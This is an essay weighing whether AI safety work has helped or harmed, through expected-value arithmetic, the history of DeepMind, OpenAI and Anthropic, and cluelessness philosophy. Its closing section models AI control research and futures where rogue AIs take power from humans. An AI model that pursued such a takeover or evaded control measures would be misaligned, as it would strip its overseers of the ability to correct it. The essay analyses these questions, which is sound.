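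A commenter called titotal suggested that effective altruists, who are prominent in AI safety, could pass on to future AIs a dangerous tendency to maximise a single measure of good, along with any flaws in how they weigh evidence. titotal also feared that warnings of doom could drive someone to violence, or distract from a threat that turns out to be more pressing. Schmied thought these further risks were interesting but probably not major. Another reader, Geoffrey Miller, thought the most significant risk was one already on the list: companies such as Anthropic recruit idealistic young people for safety work that, in his opinion, amounts to little more than public relations.

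Jamie Harris pointed out that AI might prove very beneficial and its risks easy to overcome, in which case safety work would only have delayed or prevented the benefits and used up talent and money. Schmied answered that delay is unimportant from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future, and that permanent stagnation is unlikely because groups that want to grow eventually prevail. Harris accepted that these harms look smaller from that perspective but said they could still be significant. If a patient dies in 2040 for lack of a drug that AI would have discovered in 2035 without the delay, that death is a real harm, and it looks small only from a very long-term perspective.

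Schmied still thought the field had probably done more good than harm so far. He put the chance at about 60%, but said he had no properly considered view and that his estimate could easily change. The estimate is compatible with Karnofsky's near-even odds, which were for a single project, because Karnofsky also expected better odds for the field as a whole. Schmied was bothered by a "vibe of overconfidence" in the community, which he thought could bias people towards acting when they should hold back.

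### What near-even odds require of the stakes

One reader of the post by Brinkman and his co-author inferred from odds of 51% or "50+ε%" that safety work is neutral in expectation. That ignores the sizes of the benefits and harms. Let q be the chance that a project has any effect, p the chance that the effect is good if there is one, G the average benefit when it helps and H the average harm when it hurts. Then

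expected value = q × (pG − (1 − p)H)

The project is worth doing on average if H ÷ G is less than p ÷ (1 − p). A small q makes the expected value smaller but cannot change its sign. The table shows that when p is only slightly above one half, H can be only slightly larger than G before the expected value becomes negative. Its last column gives the expected value when harms and benefits are equally large, as a share of what the project would be worth if every effect were good.

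| Chance of helping, if there is an effect | Harm can exceed benefit by up to | Value left if harm and benefit are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 51% | 4% | 2% |
| 50.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With a 51% chance of helping, the project becomes harmful in expectation once the average harm is more than about 4% larger than the average benefit. Nobody can estimate the long-run consequences of an alignment paper to within 4%. At such odds, whether the work is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether the good outcomes are bigger than the bad ones. Karnofsky didn't discuss this in the interview.

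The last column may explain why he thinks AI is probably the best cause to work on but not better "by orders and orders of magnitude". Suppose AI safety would be worth 1,000 times as much as global health if both were certain to help. If the odds that safety work helps rather than harms are 51/49, it is worth only 20 times as much, and if the chance that it helps is 50.1%, only twice as much. If global health also has uncertain long-run effects, its value needs a discount too, and the gap widens again. Karnofsky gave another reason for a modest gap when he said that good work in one field can unexpectedly help another. People once told him it was crazy to work on GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, if he understood what was coming in AI. He believes GiveWell's success ended up helping AI safety in many ways.

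But doubt about the sign doesn't always reduce a project's value. Suppose a project brings one unit of direct benefit, and its side effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 40 units. The project has only a 51% chance of helping overall, but its expected value is still one unit because the side effects average zero. Personal friction may work like this, if a researcher is as likely to win over an important person as to annoy one. The doubt about human control is different because it is about whether the direct effect is good at all. If there is a 20% chance that keeping humans in charge is as bad as we hope it is good, the expected direct benefit is only 60% of what we hoped for. Karnofsky said that uncertainty about the sign partly offsets the large impact that draws people to AI. He is right about this second kind of doubt, but side effects that are as likely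 to be good as bad don't reduce the expected impact.

The bell-curve example also shows where Karnofsky and Christiano disagree. The side effects had to be about 40 times as large as the direct benefit to bring the odds down to 51/49. Christiano thought predictable side effects are usually smaller than the benefit. Karnofsky's long list of considerations cannot settle the disagreement, because a hundred small side effects may add up to less than one large benefit.

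The case for calling the work high-impact then depends on the stakes growing faster than the odds worsen. Extending the horizon from 50 years to a billion might lower the chance of helping from 60% to 50.1%, which cuts the last column of the table by a factor of 100. But a billion years could hold far more than 100 times as many lives as the next 50, so the expected value still rises if the project's effects last and its harms are no larger than its benefits. The same stakes count equally against a project with a 49.9% chance of helping, and Karnofsky named no evidence that would distinguish the two projects.

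## The view that safety work has done more harm than good

Schmied put the acceleration of AI last on his list, but it is the main charge of people who think safety work has done more harm than good. They rely more on history than on possible side effects. People who feared advanced AI helped DeepMind find an early investor, gave OpenAI $30 million, joined its staff and later founded Anthropic, and these three companies went on to lead the race to build it. This history shows net harm only if AI would otherwise have come later or from safer developers, and only if the resulting harm outweighs the good the same people did. Participants have documented the events fairly well, but nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed away.

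### DeepMind's introduction to Peter Thiel

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AGI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. In the post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot quotes, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI and with helping DeepMind get funding when few people took the idea seriously.

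Altman is a good source on what drew him and his colleagues to AGI, but a weaker one on DeepMind, a rival he didn't help found. He also had a reason to provoke Yudkowsky, who had been blaming people like him for humanity's likely end. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met, so his influence on Altman presumably came through his writing.

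The evidence about DeepMind is more direct. Shane Legg, one of its founders, used to comment on the blog where Yudkowsky wrote, and received a prize from Yudkowsky's research institute. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* says that Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's 2010 conference. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, gives a similar account and adds that Thiel funded the conference. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis won Thiel over at a party in Thiel's home by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

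It is much less clear what would have happened without the conference. Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing for that meeting, so he was determined to reach Thiel and might have found another way. But investors willing to back AGI were rare in 2010, and Thiel was one of the few people paying for conferences about it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds safety work, also invested in DeepMind, but he says his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

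### The grant to OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the grant to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the dangers than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from the company, because the grant gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years and so a part in its early decisions.

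The value of that seat is hard to establish. Karnofsky gave this defence before November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but the episode suggests that a seat gave less control over the company than its holder might have hoped. The grant also went to people close to the grant-maker. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Dario Amodei shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy. These ties are a reason to want someone else's estimate of the grant's benefits, though they don't prove that the grant was a mistake.

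Court records from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, brought against Altman have since revealed some of the company's motives. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman proposed releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers, ideally before a competitor did. This was two months before ChatGPT came out. He argued that such releases discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

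Someone worried about a crowded race might also want fewer rivals, but Altman gave no safety reason in the quoted passage. The email is better evidence about OpenAI in 2022 than about its founders' intentions seven years earlier. It also shows why a donor who supports a company for its stated mission has to predict what its leaders will want once they have something to protect.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of the largest funders of effective altruism, among its early investors. Tallinn has replied that Bankman-Fried's company bought its shares only after Anthropic was well under way, and that the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. If he is right, safety-minded investors affected who had influence over Anthropic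 more than whether it existed. Tallinn has an interest in believing this, since he profits from the investment, though he has also called the criticism of such investments fair. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, turned down the chance to invest because he thought the company's work increased the danger and didn't want a stake to bias what he thought and said about it.

### Whether others would have built it anyway

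The journalist Karen Hao makes the boldest counterfactual claim in her book *Empire of AI*, arguing that only OpenAI could have produced enormous language models and the race to build them. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, rejects this even though he is a fierce critic of the safety field and used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. He thinks Hao gives too little weight to the steady fall in the cost of computing, which would eventually have let other companies build such models. It is unclear whether that would have taken one year or ten.

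Ngo's account of DeepMind suggests the gap could have been substantial. Around 2018, he recalls, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI expected it to come from training AI in games and simulated worlds. Hassabis doubted that a system could learn enough from language alone. Then Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI, where he had seen language models more than ten times larger than any the company had released. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving warned his new colleagues that they had to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

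At OpenAI, Amodei led the push to build larger models, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed capable systems to study. Ngo supposes that the team behind ChatGPT justified its release by thinking that someone else would do it if they didn't. He points out that the group most likely to do so was another set of researchers who said they were motivated by safety and reasoned the same way. Each group may have been right that holding back alone would achieve little, but together they could have delayed the race by staying out of it.

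Karnofsky said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a mass withdrawal today would slow AI only slightly, because he believes plenty of people who don't share his fears want to win. Wiblin suggested that things were different in 2019, when the leaders of the few serious companies were much more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, saying that a mass withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed AI more, though still only moderately. He added that the extra time would have been worth less because so few people were preparing then.

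The value of the time depends on what makes the safety field grow. Suppose that without safety advocates, ChatGPT would have appeared in 2025 instead of 2022, and every later system would also have come three years later. If researchers and governments take the danger seriously only after using something like ChatGPT, little safety work would have been done in the three extra years, as Karnofsky assumes. But if the field would have kept growing anyway, the world would have three more years of work by a much larger field before the dangerous systems arrive.

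The amount of preparation time lost matters as much as how useful that time would have been. If each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, then speeding AI up by three years raises it by three points, and careful people at the leading companies must have lowered it by more than that to reduce the risk overall. If safety advocates sped AI up by only six months, a reduction of more than half a point is enough. No one has reliable figures for either effect. The record makes it plausible that safety advocates sped AI up, perhaps considerably, but it can't show that they made the outcome worse.

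Altman's remark was partly about Yudkowsky's warnings, and these are harder to blame than the companies. *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* suggested, without full confidence, that AI progress and talk of doom feed each other. In the discussion that followed, one reader joked that people who hear of a machine strong enough to kill everyone will conclude that it is also strong enough to make them billionaires. Another objected that nobody should blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima without considering how physics might otherwise have developed. A third thought that people would have built AI without the warnings, perhaps a little more slowly, and with nobody worried about it. If silence would delay AI only briefly, the delay isn't worth losing the chance that someone will act on the warning.

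### Ngo's case against the field's integrity

Ngo draws harsh conclusions from this history but does not claim net harm. He writes that he isn't confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He is confident, however, that nobody should trust people with great power if they tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls "pessimization". He says the same of communities that fail to hold such people accountable. He also denies that "alignment research", under any definition now in wide use, is robustly good.

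Ngo's main example of bad reasoning is the argument from "overhangs". If companies have plenty of chips but use them inefficiently, someone who discovers a better method could make AI much more capable almost overnight, which would be dangerous. Some safety advocates therefore argued for making the easy improvements early, so that later progress would be more gradual. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would still hold progress back. They used it to defend faster research and more investment, while others in the field worked on getting visas for AI researchers or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project.

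Any one of these arguments could be sound, since removing one bottleneck does little if another remains, but they can't all be, because removing every bottleneck makes AI arrive faster. Ngo adds that many of the same advocates now take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve its own software so quickly that a shortage of chips wouldn't slow it down. He doesn't expect this to happen, but argues that if it does, their earlier efforts will have hastened it.

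Ngo thinks that a desire for money, prestige and influence helped such arguments succeed, and says their appeal was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once voted down a post criticising the field's silence about AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He recalls that Altman argued faster research would make later progress smoother. Ngo was shocked to learn afterwards that Altman planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would have the opposite effect, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

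This is strong evidence about Ngo's own motives but weaker evidence about other people's. Altman might have changed his mind, or believed both things without noticing the conflict. After seeing further evidence, Ngo also withdrew his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper showing how predictably AI improves with size. He sides with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, in disputing Christiano's claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success. That disagreement is about one technique and shouldn't be counted as Habryka's verdict on the whole field.

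Jan, a researcher whose group is called ACS, replied to Ngo that people get almost no credit for harm they avoid. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them work through problems in writing. It published none of them and continued its theoretical work, and it has since had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He also observed that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's few examples of integrity, became well known by leaving OpenAI on principle, and that someone with enough foresight never to join would have had no such platform.

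The first of these points matters for the historical argument too. Safety researchers' contributions to language models are publicly known, but the ideas that cautious groups kept to themselves are not. A tally of known cases will therefore overstate how much the field sped AI up. However, offsetting something like ChatGPT would take a great many unpublished ideas, especially if other people soon had the same ones.

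Ngo also thinks safety work has become a means of political control. When Anthropic began training its models to be "harmless", he says, its examples of harm were largely violations of political correctness, such as gender bias or offensive language. He compares this to the way social media companies removed unpopular opinions, many of them right-wing. His classification is debatable, since people of any party may object to a model that writes extremist propaganda. But if conservatives come to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for censorship, they may also resist measures to prevent catastrophes that would hurt everyone. Ngo is more enthusiastic about the movement to pause AI, which he considers courageous, but he doubts that it can reliably tell which policies would help a dictator concentrate power.

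### Critics who want AI sooner

Other critics have the opposite complaint, that safety work slows AI down. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. This is a more strident version of Jamie Harris's point about delayed benefits. It applies only to safety work that slows AI down, such as campaigns for strict regulation.

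Suppose delaying AI by a year causes five million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,600. People who think the danger is real and that a year of preparation would reduce it will consider that threshold low, while those who regard extinction as a fantasy will see five million deaths and no benefit. The argument therefore depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and whether people would use the delay well.

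The complaint about regulation is similar. In a conversation with each other, Karnofsky and Wiblin both said they favour letting almost every technology develop freely and fixing problems as they arise, and Karnofsky wished that governments regulated many existing technologies less. They make an exception for AI because, in Karnofsky's words, it could be "the second advanced species ever". A critic can share all their suspicions of regulators and disagree only about whether AI should be an exception.

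Critics who say safety work has slowed AI and those who blame safety advocates for the AI race can't both be right about the overall effect on speed. They may be right about different parts of the field, if the people who helped found the AI companies sped AI up and those now lobbying for laws slow it down. But if the first group had the larger effect, people who want AI as soon as possible should count Yudkowsky's influence as a benefit.

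### The careful company at the frontier

Founding or joining an AI company is the most controversial thing safety advocates have done, and many of them defend it. Karnofsky set out the case in 2023. A company that was reasonably competitive but more worried than its rivals could earn money for safety research, develop practices others would copy, and give worried people experience and credibility they could later use in government or elsewhere. If it got several months ahead, it could use its own AI to work on safety before anyone else caught up. He thought it needn't speed up the race much if it never released anything more advanced than its competitors already had.

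He also considered this the riskiest of the approaches he recommended. He warned that until AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, a company's leaders can almost always argue that they must move fast now to stay relevant and do good later. Outsiders have no foolproof way to tell whether to believe them.

The condition about releases has not lasted. By 2025 Karnofsky himself said that many people thought Anthropic had the best models in the world, and he presented this as a strength. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT. But he thinks that if Amodei had said publicly that he intended not to advance the frontier, people could have held him to it when he changed course. Ngo wrote in August 2026 that no employee had publicly resigned over the change.

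Anthropic then gave up a more formal restraint. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Karnofsky had spent much of his first six months at Anthropic thinking about how to revise the policy, and his interview suggests how one might defend the change. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it stopped, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring talented people. He rejected the idea that the companies would all rather slow down but have failed to coordinate. Someone surrounded by tigers, he said, doesn't betray anyone by trying to kill the tigers. On this view,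 a company's promise to pause even if others don't would only help its less careful rivals. But this is the kind of argument he had warned about in 2023. A company that can pause only when it is well ahead may never pause in a close race, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Ngo thinks people should choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves. He says reasoning this way would make them less willing to race on the grounds that "we're the good guys", since other people tell themselves the same thing. He compares clever arguments about timing to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. Karnofsky accepts such group reasoning where others really would act alike, as with littering, but sees almost no connection between his choices and those of most people racing to build AI. The history of OpenAI and DeepMind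 suggests that the connection used to be stronger, because several of the people who made the crucial choices thought much as he does.

Karnofsky weighs the downsides of competing against the good Anthropic can do by influencing other AI companies. He hopes that it will make safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt, attract staff by behaving responsibly so that rivals have to do the same, and publish what it learns from its own models. His examples include filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and a system for studying how customers use AI without exposing their private conversations. He admits that the most widely adopted methods so far, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are also the most disputed, since companies may have adopted them because they make better products. The best evidence of a useful influence would be a rival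 adopting a safety measure despite a commercial downside.

Such a case may have arisen on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, and he committed Anthropic to the first unilaterally. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right".

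Defenders can see this as the careful company doing what Karnofsky hoped. Altman would have had much less reason to match a promise from a small charity. Critics can reply that Amodei was asking the industry to slow a race he had helped start at OpenAI and rejoined at Anthropic, and that he asked seven months after Anthropic gave up its own pledge to pause. Both descriptions are accurate, but a better test will be whether the evaluators can delay a release and whether any company gives up a lead because of their findings.

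The responses also bear on Karnofsky's view of the race. In 2025 he predicted that almost nothing would change if everyone in AI said what they really thought, and said he would be very surprised if Musk or Mark Zuckerberg secretly wished to slow down. He seems to have been right about Zuckerberg, who implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Musk's three-word response fits the prediction less well, though Musk gave up nothing by making it and committed himself to nothing. If several leading companies would accept a slower pace as long as their rivals did too, the race is closer to a coordination failure than Karnofsky believed, and his case for competing in it is weaker.

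## The view that nobody can tell whether it helps or harms

Karnofsky's "50+ε%" implies that safety work is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. Others think it has done net harm. Anthony DiGiovanni thinks the evidence supports neither view, nor the view that help and harm are equally likely. His argument grew out of an older one in moral philosophy that wasn't about AI.

### Lenman and the drowning boy

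Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, attacked consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. His argument starts from how easily people's actions change who is born. If something delays a couple by a few seconds, they will almost certainly conceive a different child, who will do different things and have different descendants. Stopping a stranger to ask the time can therefore alter history for as long as there are people. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) calls the foreseeable consequences of such acts "a drop in the ocean" of the actual ones.

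The handout sets out Lenman's argument with a deliberately shocking case. The Holocaust greatly changed who was born afterwards. If all of an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right or wrong, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But we can tell that he did, so consequentialism must be false.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a story told by a priest, Max Tremmel. According to Tremmel, Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as music director of Passau cathedral, said he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. If the story is true, one good deed had catastrophic consequences that nobody could have foreseen at the time.

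Kühberger may still have had good reason to jump in. One reply to Lenman, suggested in the handout, is that a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives may also be at stake. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's article, similarly argues that high stakes we can't see don't invalidate ordinary judgments of expected value. Kühberger could see that a boy was drowning, and he had no reason to think that this boy was more likely than any other to become a dictator.

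### When ignorance is symmetrical

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves developed this reply in detail in *Cluelessness* (2016). She accepts that we can almost never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another. She rejects the idea that an act's effects fade over time, because the number of people whose identities it changes grows with each generation. She also denies that the actual effects will balance out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the number of effects.

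But the expected total is still exactly zero, and Greaves thinks that is what should guide a decision. Suppose someone wonders whether to help an old lady across the road. Helping her might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every such story there is an equally plausible one in which walking past leads to the dictator. If each story has probability p and the dictator would do D units of harm, then

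expected advantage of helping = direct benefit − pD + pD = direct benefit

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. Her answer relies on a principle of indifference, under which someone with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give them equal probability. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can produce contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. She thinks the principle clearly applies to the old lady example, since the two stories about the dictator match in every detail.

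Some cases lack this symmetry. In what she calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect the indirect effects of one option to be better, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Saving a child's life changes the size of the population, both directly and through later births, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign money for health care might also make governments less likely to provide it themselves. These indirect effects could be larger than the benefit to the child, and nobody can be confident whether they are bad overall.

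There are specific reasons to expect both benefits and harms from safety work. If a team publishes a method for making AI models obey instructions, the method can prevent accidents, but it may also reassure a company enough that it releases its models faster. Keeping the method private is not equally likely to reassure the company, so this risk doesn't cancel out. The chance that the paper delays a reader's bus and so changes who is born can be ignored, because not publishing is just as likely to have an effect of that kind.

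*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Greaves, by contrast, points out that choosing a degree, deciding whether to have children and giving up caffeine also involve conflicting reasons with no obvious way to weigh them, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. She concludes that people may be giving too much weight to the feeling of paralysis when they choose between charities, or that her three conditions don't explain where it comes from.

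### Mogensen's two charities

Andreas Mogensen, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, used Greaves's ideas to question a comparison that most effective altruists consider easy, between the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to give a critically ill child a special experience. One boy recovering from leukaemia, for example, spent a day as Batman's sidekick while thousands cheered him through San Francisco. According to 2018 GiveWell figures that Mogensen cites, the Against Malaria Foundation could achieve something as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197.

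Mogensen doesn't dispute these figures, but he argues that they leave out most of what matters to someone who wants to do the most good over the whole future. The long-run effects of saving lives with bed nets are so uncertain that no single assignment of probabilities adequately reflects the evidence. He suggests representing a donor's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each assigning its own probabilities to the possible outcomes. A belief represented this way is called an imprecise credence.

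Under the maximality rule, the donor should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in her set. Suppose she has two functions. Under one, bed nets are worth 50 units more than a child's wish, because a larger population turns out well. Under the other, they are worth 30 units less. She then has no reason based on total consequences to prefer either charity, although she may still prefer one for other reasons.

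Mogensen claims only that this rule is plausible enough to take seriously, and he admits that it has an odd result. Suppose one option is worth 10 on the first function and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and a third is worth 4 on both. The third option is never the best, but the rule permits it because neither of the others beats it on both functions. He thinks the alternatives he considers have problems too. He says he isn't trying to show that the challenge is unanswerable. He concludes that effective altruists lack a compelling theory that takes the far future and our uncertainty about it seriously while still supporting their usual priorities.

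Karnofsky also thinks the odds that bed nets do more good than harm over a billion years are very close to 50/50. But someone who accepts his odds can still multiply a slight advantage by enormous stakes and conclude that the project is worthwhile. On Mogensen's account, larger stakes don't settle the question, because they magnify the loss on one probability function as much as the gain on the other.

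### DiGiovanni's three premises

Greaves and Mogensen wrote mainly about possibilities that people can describe but can't weigh. DiGiovanni adds a problem he calls unawareness. People picture many possible outcomes too vaguely to say how good they would be, and they haven't thought of others at all. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, one that leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe, and an enormous number of futures that nobody has imagined.

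DiGiovanni developed the argument in a 2025 series of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. *Cluelessness*, his restatement published on 19 June 2026, divides it into three premises about impartial altruism, the aim of improving the world for everyone who counts, wherever and whenever they live.

**The normative premise** is DiGiovanni's view that preferring one action to another for impartial reasons requires an argument that its total consequences are better in expectation. More exactly, one must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of oneself, with the same evidence but able to add up every possible consequence, would give the action a higher expected value. A rule of thumb isn't enough unless someone can explain why following it tends to improve those total consequences. Byrnes, for instance, would bet on the team that studies the rulebook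 because it is trying. DiGiovanni would ask why trying should improve the whole future when nobody has played the game before.

The conceptual premise is that if people's understanding of two actions is coarse enough, they have no argument that the idealised judge would prefer either one or rank them equally. The actions are then incomparable. DiGiovanni denies that people must assign each action a precise expected value, or even that they must always reach a best guess about which action is better. He had defended vague degrees of belief in an earlier post, *Should you go with your best guess*, while granting that accepting them needn't change anyone's priorities much; that depends on how vague the beliefs are.

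**The empirical premise** is that our understanding of any two actions' total consequences is that coarse. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgment when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. Someone treating a headache meets both conditions, but someone trying to improve the whole future meets neither and has good reason to expect surprises. For example, a person who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to build superintelligent AI as quickly as possible so that it could prevent other disasters.

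He also doesn't think that a more careful list of possibilities would solve the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is easy to tell if an AI is conscious, already produce 1,024 types of future, each still too broad to value precisely. The possibilities that occur to people may also be an unrepresentative sample. People who like to act may think of reasons why their projects will work, anxious people may think of dangers, and everyone in a small community tends to read the same things.

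DiGiovanni concludes from these premises that no one has an impartial altruistic reason to choose any action over any other, including working on AI safety over doing nothing. Critics reply that unknown effects cancel out in expectation, or that people have to choose something and so need a best guess, but he rejects both replies.

DiGiovanni says that he feels relatively confused about the normative premise and about his case against best guesses, and that few people have examined either. He also says that humans are probably clueless at present about every pair of actions, but that much more evidence and better concepts could plausibly change this for some pairs.

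Which premise someone rejects affects what they should do. Someone who thinks it is acceptable to ignore effects they can't judge should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. Someone who insists on a best guess about everything should include even the strangest considerations in it. Someone who thinks a cautious strategy avoids the problem, perhaps saving money until the situation is clearer, should follow that strategy instead of funding projects whose value depends on arbitrary estimates.

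### Expected value as a range

To apply the argument to an actual project, DiGiovanni needs a version of expected value that allows for unawareness. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, builds one in four steps:

1. List the broad possibilities one is aware of, and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Describe several more specific versions of each possibility.
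3. Give each version a value, and use a set of probability distributions to represent how likely the versions are, given the action.
4. Calculate the action's expected value under each distribution, and keep all the results.

Suppose an AI takeover has only two possible outcomes, one worth 0 and the other worth 10. If their probabilities are 80% and 20% respectively, the expected value of a takeover is 2. If the probabilities are reversed, it is 8. DiGiovanni reports the range from 2 to 8 instead of averaging it to 5, because he sees no more reason to weight the two distributions equally than to weight them some other way.

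One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution. This is Mogensen's maximality rule applied to outcomes that people can describe only roughly. One action can be better than another even if their ranges of expected value overlap. If action A is worth 3 and 9 under the two distributions, and B is worth 2 and 8, A is better because its value is higher under both. If C is worth 5 under both, it is incomparable with A because A is worth less than C under the first distribution and more under the second.

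A small improvement to one of two equally good actions makes it the better one, but it may not settle a choice between incomparable actions. If publishing a paper and not publishing it had exactly the same expected value, any extra benefit from publishing would make it the better option. Suppose instead that publishing is 10 units better than not publishing under one probability distribution and 5 units worse under another. Adding one unit to the value of publishing changes these figures to +11 and −4, so the options are still incomparable. This is why DiGiovanni doesn't treat a project's expected value as zero.

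His rule also makes it less useful to know that a project is robustly positive. Suppose project A is 1 unit better than doing nothing under both distributions, while project B is 10 units better under one and 5 units worse under the other. Only A is robustly positive, but the rule gives no reason to choose it over B, because A isn't better than B under both distributions. The rule does exclude doing nothing, because A is better than that under both distributions.

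### The case study of AI control

DiGiovanni applies this method to research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if their goals conflict with those of the people running them. He assumes that this research matters mainly by changing the probabilities of four long-lasting futures. In three of them, a civilisation from Earth spreads through space with its values permanently fixed by AIs that have taken power from humans (Rogue), by fairly benevolent humans (Benevolent), or by fairly malevolent ones (Malevolent). The fourth (Other) covers everything else, including a war that prevents anyone on Earth from colonising space. The net effect of the research is the sum of the change in each future's probability multiplied by that future's value.

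He considers these ranges consistent with the evidence. The probabilities are in percentage points, and the values are on a scale where a rogue-AI future is worth between 0 and 1.

| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

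Control research might raise the chance of an AI takeover by making companies complacent or speeding up AI progress, so the first range includes increases in that chance. The values overlap because some rogue AIs might create a better future than some humans would. "Other" could be worth as much as 1.5 because aliens might make good use of the space that people on Earth never reach.

DiGiovanni then chose three pairs of estimates from these ranges. Each cell in the table below is a change in probability multiplied by a value, and the last column gives the total in hundredths of a unit.

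| Assumption | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent future is very good | −2 × 0.7 | +1 × 2 | +0.1 × −0.2 | +0.9 × 0 | **+0.58** |
| Benevolent future is disappointing | −2 × 0.7 | +1 × 0.2 | +0.1 × −0.2 | +0.9 × 0 | **−1.22** |
| Takeover risk falls | −0.5 × 0 | +1 × 0.6 | +0.5 × −0.1 | −1 × 0.5 | **+0.05** |
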